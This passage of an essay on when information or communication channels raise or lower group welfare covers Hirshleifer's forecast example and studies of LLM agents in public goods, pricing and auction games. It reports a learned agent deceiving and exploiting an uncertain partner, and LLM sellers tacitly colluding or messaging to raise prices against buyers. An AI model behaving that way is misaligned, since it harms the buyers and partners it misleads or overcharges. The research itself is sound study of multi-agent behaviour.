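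A fact that reaches agents directly can leave all of them worse off, because each has its own reason to act on it. This is consistent with the earlier result that opening a channel can't lower the welfare of the best equilibrium, since that result relies on agents being free to ignore cheap talk. Even with cheap talk, agents may settle on a worse equilibrium.

### A forecast that prevents insurance

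*The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) gives the standard example, showing that a community of risk-averse traders would pay a knowledgeable outsider to keep the future secret until they had finished trading.

Suppose one farmer will harvest 160 sacks of corn in a wet year and 40 in a dry one, and a second farmer the reverse. Wet and dry years are equally likely. If the farmers sign a contract before they know the weather, each can have 100 sacks either way. If a reliable forecast comes first, the farmer who expects the good harvest has no reason to sign. Let each farmer value $c$ sacks at $\ln c$, so that an extra sack matters less to someone who already has many. An insured farmer gets $\ln 100 \approx 4.61$. A farmer who will hear the forecast before trading expects

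$$\tfrac12 \ln 160 + \tfrac12 \ln 40 = \ln 80 \approx 4.38$$

The forecast is therefore as bad for each farmer as losing 20 of the 100 sacks. $W$ falls from 9.21 to 8.76, although the forecast is free and correct. (An experimenter who counted sacks would see no change, since there are 200 in every case.)

A forecast that arrives after the farmers have signed does no harm. Its effect also depends on whether they can use it to produce more, as Hirshleifer acknowledged. If it let them plant a better crop, both would gain as long as every harvest rose by more than a quarter.

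People sometimes avoid information for this reason. Hatchondo (2005), in *The Value of Information with Heterogeneous Agents and Partially Revealing Prices*, cites a survey of relatives of people with a hereditary form of breast and ovarian cancer. Of these relatives, 57% declined a free genetic test, some because they might lose their health insurance. In Hatchondo's own model, however, better information can also make it easier to share risk, by bringing together the beliefs of traders who disagree about the odds. *The Two Faces of Information* describes a similar trade-off, in which public information helps people prepare for shocks on their own but weakens the market in which they could insure one another.

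Hirshleifer also gave an example in which information can be very valuable to a trader who alone has it but leaves the group's total unchanged. All traders have the same endowment, and they cannot change the amount of corn. If everyone learns the future, everyone's expected utility stays at 9.54. If only one trader learns it, that trader can expect 10.21, or 10.88 by speculating, but only at the expense of the others.

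### Ten language models that watch each other

Hirshleifer's traders are perfectly rational. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (Ilami and Heydari, 2026) tests whether information can also hurt a group of language models. Ten copies of Qwen2.5 7B played six games for 20 rounds each. By default, each agent saw its own history and an anonymous summary of the group's last result, such as the attendance at a bar. After the first round, the researchers added up to 90 observation links, each of which let one agent see another's past actions. All 90 together let every agent see every other agent's actions. The links did not reveal payoffs, and the agents could not send messages.

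In one of the first two games below, agents look for a better option whose value is the same for everyone. In the other, they try to make their guesses add up to a hidden number. In the stag hunt, an agent gets 12 for a hare, or 20 for the stag if all ten agents hunt it. In the public goods game, an agent loses half a token for each token it contributes, after receiving its share of the return, and the group's total rises by four tokens. In the threshold version, the project pays only after total contributions reach 800. In the bar game, an agent who goes out earns 10 if at most six agents go and −2 if more do, while an agent who stays home earns 1.

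The table gives discounted group welfare, averaged over 12 runs. The maximums follow from the payoffs. The last column is the rank correlation, across all seven levels tested, between welfare and the number of links. It would be +1 if more links always went with higher welfare.

| Game | No links | 90 links | Maximum | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown option | 1,823 | 2,031 | 2,053 | +0.89 |
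| Guessing a sum | −8,640 | −5,665 | 0 | +0.35 |
| Stag hunt | 2,082 | 2,408 | 2,566 | +0.06 |
| Public goods | 9,299 | 5,514 | 12,830 | −0.60 |
| Threshold public goods | 3,628 | 2,793 | 5,500–5,800 | −0.24 |
| Crowded bar | 192 | 125 | 821 | −0.54 |

Welfare tended to rise or stay level in the first three games, where what attracts an individual agent is broadly good for the group. It tended to fall in the last three, where agents can free-ride or crowd each other out. None of the curves was smooth. In the threshold game, welfare fell until about 40 links, recovered almost completely by 70, then dropped to its lowest point at 90. Ilami and Heydari suggest that links spread free-riding in this game but also help the agents reach the threshold together.

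They attribute the overall pattern to imitation. In five of the six games, agents moved towards what visible agents had just done, and responded more to them than to agents they couldn't see. In the public goods game, this mostly spread low contributions. Judging from the totals, the average contribution fell from about 13 tokens out of 20 to about 6. Contributing nothing is the selfish choice in any single round, so the links moved these agents closer to acting selfishly.

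In the bar game, agents instead moved away from what they had seen others do. With 90 links they earned 125, slightly less than the 128 they would have earned if everyone had stayed home every night.

Earnings also depended on how the links were arranged. The public goods groups earned 8,870 with 40 links centred on a few hubs, nearly as much as with no links. They earned 6,189 when the 40 links formed two tight clusters joined by a bridge. The clustered layout was also the worst in the other two games with conflicting interests. The study ran 1,080 episodes in total, including those in a smaller test of when to reveal information.

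The evidence is narrow because it all comes from one small model and includes only one congestion game. Welfare rises or stays level in three games and falls in the other three, and this clean split has a p-value of 0.05, the lowest possible for six games divided this way. The split also depends on how the researchers grouped the games, since they describe the threshold game as a hybrid but count it among the games with conflict.

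The links also differ from messages because they only show past actions, so agents can't use them to share their plans. Agents in the bar game could have used messages to agree on a rota. In the negotiation game from *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, where buyers also had to share a limited supply, talk more than tripled joint efficiency when conflict was greatest. So the rule that information hurts when interests conflict may not carry over from links to talk.

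### A control with little room to improve

Ilami and Heydari included the stag hunt as a control. They expected the model to hunt the stag however much it could see, so that welfare would stay flat. They call the game saturated because groups with no links already did about as well as the payoffs allow. A flat result in a saturated task is not evidence about the value of information, because welfare has little room to rise. Likewise, a channel can't help a group that has already reached the pooled ceiling.

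The averages only partly support this description. Groups with no links earned 81% of the maximum, groups with 25 links 72%, and groups with 90 links 94%. Yet a randomly chosen group with no links was slightly more likely to beat a group with 90 links than to lose to it. This could happen if most groups hunted the stag successfully with or without links, while a few groups without links failed badly. The links may then have helped only those few groups, but 12 runs per level are too few to tell.

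Published studies that find no gain from communication often leave open whether a gain was possible. *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (2026) reports that CooperBench, a benchmark that tells agents to coordinate code changes, found no reliable improvement from communication. Interpreting that result requires knowing how much better a perfectly coordinated team could have done.

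### More cooperation, less welfare

Communication can also lower the total payoff, even when it makes agents more cooperative. Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, tested four different models in a public goods game in which players could pay to punish each other. When contributions were multiplied by 1.6, communication raised the contribution rate from 48% to 71%, but the average payoff fell from 184.4 to 127.5. Each contributed token increased the group's total payoff, so the fall must have come from punishment. When contributions were multiplied by 4, communication raised the contribution rate to 100% and the average payoff from 457.9 to 480.0.

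A channel can also lead agents to overdo a useful act. In the cleaning and harvesting game, Tirapongprasert and colleagues found that a channel lowered the total reward per round from 9.38 to 8.38 in a group of three neutral agents and one benevolent agent, because the agents coordinated on cleaning so much that they left apples unpicked. In a group of three benevolent agents and one deceiver, the channel raised the total from 10.18 to 11.27, but each benevolent agent's reward fell from 2.14 to 1.38. By $\Delta W$ alone, the channel looks harmful in the honest group and helpful in the group with the deceiver.

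The effect of communication also depends on who hears the messages. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), public messages raised average cooperation among language models from 59% to 92%, but private messages raised it only to 70%. Gemini's cooperation rose from 55.5% to 99.5% when all forms of communication were allowed, but fell to 31.5% when only private messages were allowed.

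### A signal that nobody sends

Total welfare can also stay flat because the agents never learn anything worth reporting. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Competitive exploration in structured environments*, model two foragers on a line of sites. Both start at a known reward of 1, and neither knows about a larger reward $R$ at the far end. Each forager has a fixed exploration rate, the probability that it moves at random instead of heading for the best reward it has found. When both are at the same reward, they split it.

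In one example, the far reward is 2.1 and lies four steps away. If both foragers explore at a rate of 0.28, the pair earns 9,357, and neither gains by changing its rate alone. If one explores and the other stays at the known reward, the pair earns 11,082. This arrangement is also an equilibrium, and both foragers do better in it, but a pair that adjusts its rates in small increments usually ends up with both exploring.

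Wolfe and Plotkin then add a signal. When one forager reaches the far reward, the other learns of it and can switch to a second exploration rate. In the only equilibrium, both explore at a rate of 0.36 until one succeeds, and the other then stays at the near reward. The pair earns 11,362, more than any pair of strategies could earn without the signal. The forager that receives the signal benefits because it now knows it can have the near reward to itself, not because the signal helps it find the far one.

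The signal works less well when the foragers' interests conflict. Wolfe and Plotkin looked at settings in which both foragers explore at the worst equilibrium although a better outcome is possible. The signal removed 45 to 100% of these bad equilibria when the better outcome would benefit both foragers, depending on how far ahead they looked, but 8 to 29% when it would raise their total payoff without benefiting both.

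Communication can't raise welfare when the far reward is so small or so distant that both foragers stay at the near one. Neither explores enough to make the discovery, so neither has anything to signal. In part of this range, the pair would earn more if one forager explored, but that forager would itself earn less than if it stayed. $\Delta W$ is still zero there, and a wider channel would not change it.

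In the model, a forager can't lie or keep quiet because its signal is automatic. The model shows what true information can do for competitors, but not whether they would share it.

### Uncertainty about whether interests conflict

An older experiment combined several of these cases. Orzan, Acar and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Cooperation and Deception in Public Good Games*, trained independent learners that were sometimes unsure whether their interests conflicted. Each agent had four coins and put all or none of them in a pool, which the game multiplied by $f$ and divided equally. If $k$ of $n$ agents contribute, the total is

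$$W = 4n + 4(f-1)k$$

Contributing therefore helps the group if $f$ is above 1, but helps the contributor only if $f$ is above $n$. The value of $f$ changed from game to game, and some agents saw it only with random noise added.

When two agents were equally unsure and kept a statistical model of the noise, a channel raised contributions at $f = 1.5$ from 16% to 65%. This implies a rise in the total from 8.6 to 10.6. When only one agent was unsure and had no such model, the informed agent used the channel to exploit it. These expected rewards follow from the published contribution rates, without the channel and then with it:

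| $f$ | Informed agent | Uncertain agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.2 → 4.7 | 3.5 → 1.2 | 7.7 → 5.9 |
| 1.5 | 5.1 → 6.7 | 3.7 → 3.6 | 8.7 → 10.3 |
| 2.5 | 8.1 → 9.7 | 9.6 → 9.4 | 17.7 → 19.2 |
| 3.5 | 12.6 → 13.5 | 13.4 → 13.2 | 26.0 → 26.7 |

The uncertain agent did worse with the channel at every value of $f$, although three of its four losses were small. With the channel, it always contributed at least 95% of the time. This lowered the total at $f = 0.5$, where contributions waste coins, and raised it at the other values. Much the same deception can therefore lower or raise the total, depending on whether the act it produces is good for the group.

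In another condition, three agents all saw $f$ exactly. At $f = 3.5$ each gains by contributing whatever the others do, yet they contributed 95% of the time without a channel and 33% of the time with one. This implies that their total payoff fell from about 40 to 22. These agents had nothing to tell each other about the game, so harmful information can't explain the drop. They had probably learned badly. Orzan and colleagues had added training terms like those of Eccles and colleagues, which reward agents for reacting to messages whether or not the messages are useful.

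### Telling the cases apart

The same change in the total can have several causes, and each needs a different check:

| Total | Possible cause | Measurement that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Useful information got through | The gain disappears when the experimenter scrambles the messages |
| Rises | One agent misled the others | Some agents earn less than they did without the channel |
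| Flat | The task was saturated | Silent groups were already close to the pooled ceiling |
| Flat | Nobody had anything to report, or nobody listened | Messages don't depend on what senders saw, or don't change what listeners do |
| Flat | Some agents gained what others lost | Individual rewards change while the sum doesn't |
| Falls | Agents learned to respond badly | One agent can earn more by changing its policy while the others keep theirs |
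| Falls | Self-interested agents responded well to harmful information | No agent can earn more by changing its policy alone |

More than one cause can apply at once. For instance, a deceiver's messages may carry real information, so a scrambling test doesn't replace checking individual rewards.

When total welfare falls, the experimenter can freeze all the agents but one and search for a better policy for that one. In the three-agent game at $f = 3.5$, the search would quickly show that contributing more raises the agent's payoff, so better training should recover the loss. For the two farmers, the search would find no improvement, because neither can buy insurance once both have heard the forecast. To do better, they would need to sign the contract before hearing it.

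## Whose rewards are summed, and on what scale

Every total so far is calculated by adding one agent's points to another's as if a point were worth the same to both. Often nothing in the agents' behaviour shows whether it is, so the evaluator has to decide. The evaluator also decides which costs to subtract and whose rewards to include.

### Tripling one agent's rewards

Suppose two agents earn 4 each without a channel, and 10 and 1 with one. The total rises from 8 to 11. Now multiply all of the second agent's rewards by 3. That agent still ranks every outcome and every gamble as before, so its best responses and the game's equilibria stay the same. But the totals are now 16 without the channel and 13 with it, so $\Delta W$ has changed from 3 to −3. (Larger rewards can affect how well a network trains, but not which policy is best for it.)

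If one agent gains $g$ from the channel and the other loses $l$, the total rises only if a point for the loser counts less than $g/l$ times as much as a point for the winner. In this example the limit is 2. In the circular game at a bias of 120 degrees, the receiver gains 90 and the sender loses 30 under full exploitation, so the limit is 3. Researchers could easily report this ratio alongside $\Delta W$. If no agent loses, no rescaling can turn the total gain into a loss, which is one advantage of requiring that every agent gain.

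The ceilings depend on the scale too. A planner who maximises the sum would choose (10, 1) on the original scale and (4, 4) after the tripling. Stastny, Riché and colleagues (2021) point out in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* that using a sum means assuming we can compare gains between agents. People who doubt this usually prefer measures that survive rescaling.

### What the remedies cost

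One remedy is to rescale each agent's rewards to run from 0 to 1. Suppose (0, 0) is also possible, so that the first agent's rewards run from 0 to 10 and the second's from 0 to 4. The outcome (10, 1) then scores $1 + 0.25 = 1.25$, and (4, 4) scores $0.4 + 1 = 1.4$. Tripling the second agent's rewards no longer changes either sum.

However, the ranking now depends on which other outcomes are possible. If the game also allows (0, 20), the second agent's maximum becomes 20, and the two scores change to 1.05 and 0.6. Adding this outcome reverses the order, even though it scores only 1 and a planner would never choose it. Normalising also gives every agent's full range equal weight, even when one agent has far more at stake.

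Dividing the total by the best possible total makes different tasks easier to compare, but it doesn't help with comparing agents. If the best total is positive, dividing every outcome's total by it doesn't change their ranking. If the best total is zero, as in Ilami and Heydari's guessing game, the ratio is undefined. If the best total is negative, worse outcomes get higher ratios. For example, when the best total is −10, a total of −20 gives a ratio of 2, while the best outcome gets 1.

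Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ToMPO*, scored nine language models this way and set negative ratios to zero, which hides the difference between bad results and terrible ones. Scores ran from 0.45 to 0.88 in a public goods game. They ran from 5.4 to 8 billion in a game where linked agents benefit from each other's effort and effort has no upper limit. Payoffs in that game can grow without limit, so there is no best total to divide by, and the score mostly reflects how much effort the models chose.

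Even with a positive optimum, the ratio depends on where zero is. A pair that earns 8 out of a possible 10 scores 80%. If the experimenter adds 45 to each agent's reward, the same pair earns 98 out of 100 and scores 98%. Stastny and colleagues avoid this by first subtracting the total that agents get when cooperation breaks down, much as the normalised score $S$ subtracts the independent ceiling.

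Nash welfare, the product of the agents' gains, does solve the rescaling problem. If $d_1$ and $d_2$ are what the agents get when they fail to agree (the no-agreement point), the product is

$$(R_1 - d_1)(R_2 - d_2)$$

With a no-agreement point of (0, 0), the outcome (10, 1) scores 10 and (4, 4) scores 16. Tripling the second agent's rewards triples both scores, so the order holds. But if the first agent could get 3 without an agreement, the scores become 7 and 4, and the order reverses. The evaluator therefore has to choose a no-agreement point instead of a scale.

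The rewards that agents earn in silence are an obvious candidate for the baseline. Silence then always scores zero, and the product of the agents' gains over that baseline makes sense only if no agent does worse than in silence. (If one agent loses 2 and the other loses 3, the product is 6, as if both had gained.) The product therefore can't be used to judge whether a channel that harms one agent a little and helps another a lot is worth having.

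Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, train agents on a sum of logarithms of expected rewards, which is closely related to the product. They object that a plain sum can demand extreme sacrifices, such as making a healthy person give a kidney to a stranger who would gain more than the donor lost. In their framework, an agent gives its own log-reward a weight of 1 and the other agent's a weight of $\alpha$. In the notation used earlier for the Prisoner's Dilemma, if $T$ is larger than $R$, mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium at

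$$\alpha = \frac{\ln T - \ln R}{\ln R - \ln S}$$

How much altruism ($\alpha$) the agents seem to need depends on where the evaluator sets zero on the payoff scale. Susan and Roberto get 7 each if both work hard ($R$). If only one does, the one who slacks gets 8 ($T$) and the other gets 5 ($S$). Using the logarithms of these payoffs, the required $\alpha$ is about 0.40. But logarithms exist only for positive numbers, so the general definition first subtracts the lowest possible payoff, which here is 5. This turns $S$ into 0, whose logarithm is minus infinity, so any positive $\alpha$ is enough.

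### Agents that disagree about what is fair

Even with a common scale and no-agreement point, agents can disagree about which good outcome to aim for. Suppose two people want to go to a concert together. Bach is worth 4 to the first and 1 to the second, Stravinsky is worth 2 to each, and going separately is worth nothing. The sum of their rewards is higher for Bach, by 5 to 4, but the worst-off person's reward is higher for Stravinsky, by 2 to 1. The product is highest if they choose by tossing a fair coin that both can see. Their expected rewards are then 3 and 1.5, so the product is $3 \times 1.5 = 4.5$, compared with 4 for either concert alone.

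Stastny and colleagues trained agents on a repeated game of this kind. Each agent learned a policy that maximised a particular welfare function, along with a way of punishing partners that departed from it. Some maximised the sum of rewards, and others a function that penalises inequality. When the researchers paired agents that had trained separately, performance fell a little if both used the same function and sharply if they used different ones. In a second game, where agents collected coins on a grid, some agents treated a partner's moves towards a fairer outcome as cheating and punished the partner. But in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, which has only one obvious cooperative outcome, separately trained agents mostly cooperated.

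A low total doesn't show that the agents were selfish, because each may have been pursuing an outcome that most people would call fair. Scoring by the sum alone would also penalize a pair that always chose Stravinsky, since it earns 4 out of a possible 5. Stastny and colleagues score each pair under every welfare function in the experiment and keep the highest score, so a pair that maximizes any one of these functions gets full marks.

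They also built agents that accept several welfare functions and switch when their partner seems to be following a different one. Coordination then failed only if the two agents had no acceptable function in common. But flexible agents are easier to exploit, because an agent that accepts either function ends up following whichever one a less flexible partner insists on. The researchers suggest that future agents might discuss which principle to use. A channel could then raise $W$ even if the agents had no facts to share, though the researchers didn't test this.

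Even the case against an extreme outcome can depend on how rewards are compared between agents. Stastny and colleagues argue that no impartial welfare function would rank rewards of (1, 11) above (15, 10), where "impartial" means that it doesn't matter which agent gets which reward. That is true on the scale given, but if each of the second agent's points is worth 100 of the first's, (1, 11) has the higher total, 1,101 against 1,015.

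### Which costs to subtract

Cheap talk, by definition, doesn't reduce the sender's payoff, but real messages take time and computing power. In Lorè and colleagues' experiments, messages raised the average payoff by 0.404 points per agent per round in the game where they helped least. Deducting half a point per message would have turned this gain into a loss. In *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) model organisations that train a shared AI model without pooling their data. They define each participant's payoff as its rewards minus the costs of computation, communication, lost privacy and sanctions.

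Somebody outside the group may also pay to make it cooperate. Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment*, define welfare as the agents' total payoff minus what an institution spends on them. In their Donation Game, a cooperator pays $c$ to give its partner $b$. The institution spends $\theta$ on each cooperator, who receives $a\theta$. With $i$ cooperators, welfare is

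$$W_i = i\,\big[\,b - c - (1-a)\theta\,\big]$$

Suppose $b = 2$, $c = 1$ and $a = 0.8$, so that a fifth of each payment is wasted. In a population of 100, cooperators and defectors do equally well when the payment $\theta$ is about 1.28, and each cooperator then adds about 0.74 to welfare. A larger payment always makes cooperation more frequent, but above $\theta = 5$ each cooperator reduces welfare. An institution that considered only the frequency of cooperation could therefore raise the payment until welfare became negative.

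Nguyen and colleagues prove that welfare is highest when the payment is either zero or close to the break-even value. In this example, the best payment is zero if agents respond only weakly to differences in payoff. If $a$ is above 1, each unit spent creates more than a unit of payoff, so welfare rises with spending without limit, even if everyone already cooperates. This unlimited rise follows from the assumption about $a$ and is weak evidence about cooperation.

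Punishment does worse because the institution pays and the defector loses, so nobody receives anything directly. Using no punishment was often best, and the researchers had to make the benefit of cooperating 25 times its cost to find a case where some punishment was better.

The two goals also favoured different payments in an earlier simulation of 10,000 agents on a grid, described in *Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2025). The institution paid cooperators that had few cooperating neighbours. Among payments that kept more than 90% of agents cooperating, the cheapest scheme paid about 2.6 per cooperator, while welfare was highest at 3.0. Cooperators received every unit spent, so the payments cancelled out of welfare and the difference came from how the agents played. The researchers rescaled both curves to run from 0 to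 1, so we can't tell from the gap between 2.6 and 3.0 how much welfare the cheaper scheme gives up. In some of their settings, the same payment was best for both goals.

### Sellers who do well at buyers' expense

A group can also raise its total by taking from people the sum leaves out. Lee (2026) provides the clearest recent evidence in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, where four language-model sellers set prices for 200 periods. The sellers could see one another's past prices but could not communicate. Lee prompted them to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention coordination. Each unit cost 1 to supply. In a one-period equilibrium the sellers would charge 1.33, and a monopolist that owned all four firms would charge 2.05.

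The table shows results for markets in which all four sellers used the same small model, averaged over the last 50 periods of 20 runs. Buyers' surplus is the value buyers get from their purchases minus the price they pay.

| Market | Sellers' profit | Buyers' surplus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive benchmark | 0.33 | 1.02 | 1.35 |
| Monopoly benchmark | 0.80 | 0.36 | 1.16 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 1.21 |
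| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 0.44 | 0.86 | 1.30 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.55 |

If we count only the sellers, the Claude market looks like excellent cooperation. The sellers earn more than twice the competitive profit, which is 79% of the way from competitive to monopoly profit (72% for Gemini). Buyers lose 0.52 compared with competition. About 0.38 of that goes to the sellers, and the other 0.14 is lost because some people who would have paid more than the product cost to supply no longer buy it.

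Buyers can do badly even when sellers' profits are low. GPT's prices drifted up to an average of 2.62, above the monopoly price, so both sides did worse than under competition. Four of the 20 Gemini runs got stuck at 3.00, every seller's opening price.

These results come from one prompt and four cheap models, and other set-ups give different results. With one seller of each model, buyers kept 0.98, close to the competitive level. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found in *How language model agents reshape price competition* that sellers could keep prices high when they set a price every period from a full record of past prices. Sellers that updated less often, from summaries of their own profits, moved towards competition when they faced copies of themselves. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) presents a model in which high prices are harder to sustain when some sellers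 are less patient than others.

The harm to buyers can also depend on a third party. In the simulations of *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026), sellers and a sales platform learned to exploit the biases of AI shopping agents. Buyers' surplus fell by 37.1% when both learned, but rose by 9.6% when only the sellers did.

In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025), five sellers and five buyers, all language models, traded for 30 rounds. Each lot was worth 80 to a seller and 100 to a buyer. When sellers could message each other, they coordinated more and asked for higher prices, and the average trade price rose from 87.71 to 90.52. But the sellers' total profit fell from 613 to 451, probably because they made fewer sales. With ten sessions in each condition, the confidence intervals for profit overlap, so the fall could be due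 to chance.

Including the buyers in the total here shows the lost trades but not how much the sellers overcharged. Every trade creates 20 points however the two sides split them, so the total for all ten agents is 20 times the number of trades. Dividing the sellers' profit by their average margin suggests about 43 trades with messages and 79 without, or totals of roughly 860 and 1,590.

### When the sum has a real unit

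Defenders of the sum can reply that the rescaling problem disappears when rewards share a real unit, such as money. Tripling one agent's rewards is then an accounting error, like adding yen to euros without converting them. If the sum also includes everyone affected and all the costs, it measures how much there is to share.

In that case the sum can be a better measure than the product. Suppose one plan earns two firms gains of 100 and 2, and another earns them 40 and 6. The product is higher for the second plan, at 240 against 200. But under the first plan, the firm with 100 could pay the other 5, leaving them with 95 and 7, which is more for both than the second plan gives them. The product ranks plans the same way whatever units each firm's gains are measured in, even when those units are meaningful.

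This seems right for many business uses, though the same amount of money may matter more to some people than to others. In Hirshleifer's example, the forecast left the two farmers' number of sacks unchanged but made both worse off. The larger total is also better for everyone only if the payment that makes it so actually takes place.

Many experiments have a natural unit of reward. In Harvest, each agent earns 1 per apple, so the group's undiscounted total is the number of apples collected. Treating this total as a measure of group welfare requires the judgement that an apple matters equally whoever collects it, which is easy to accept when the agents are interchangeable.

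A summed reward is harder to accept when one agent's reward measures delivery speed and another's measures energy saved, because adding them requires an exchange rate. A warehouse operator who owns both agents can set that rate, since the total then reflects the operator's own priorities. If the agents work for different companies, neither company has the authority to set the rate for the other, so an evaluator should report each agent's reward and the range of exchange rates over which the communication channel still raises the total.
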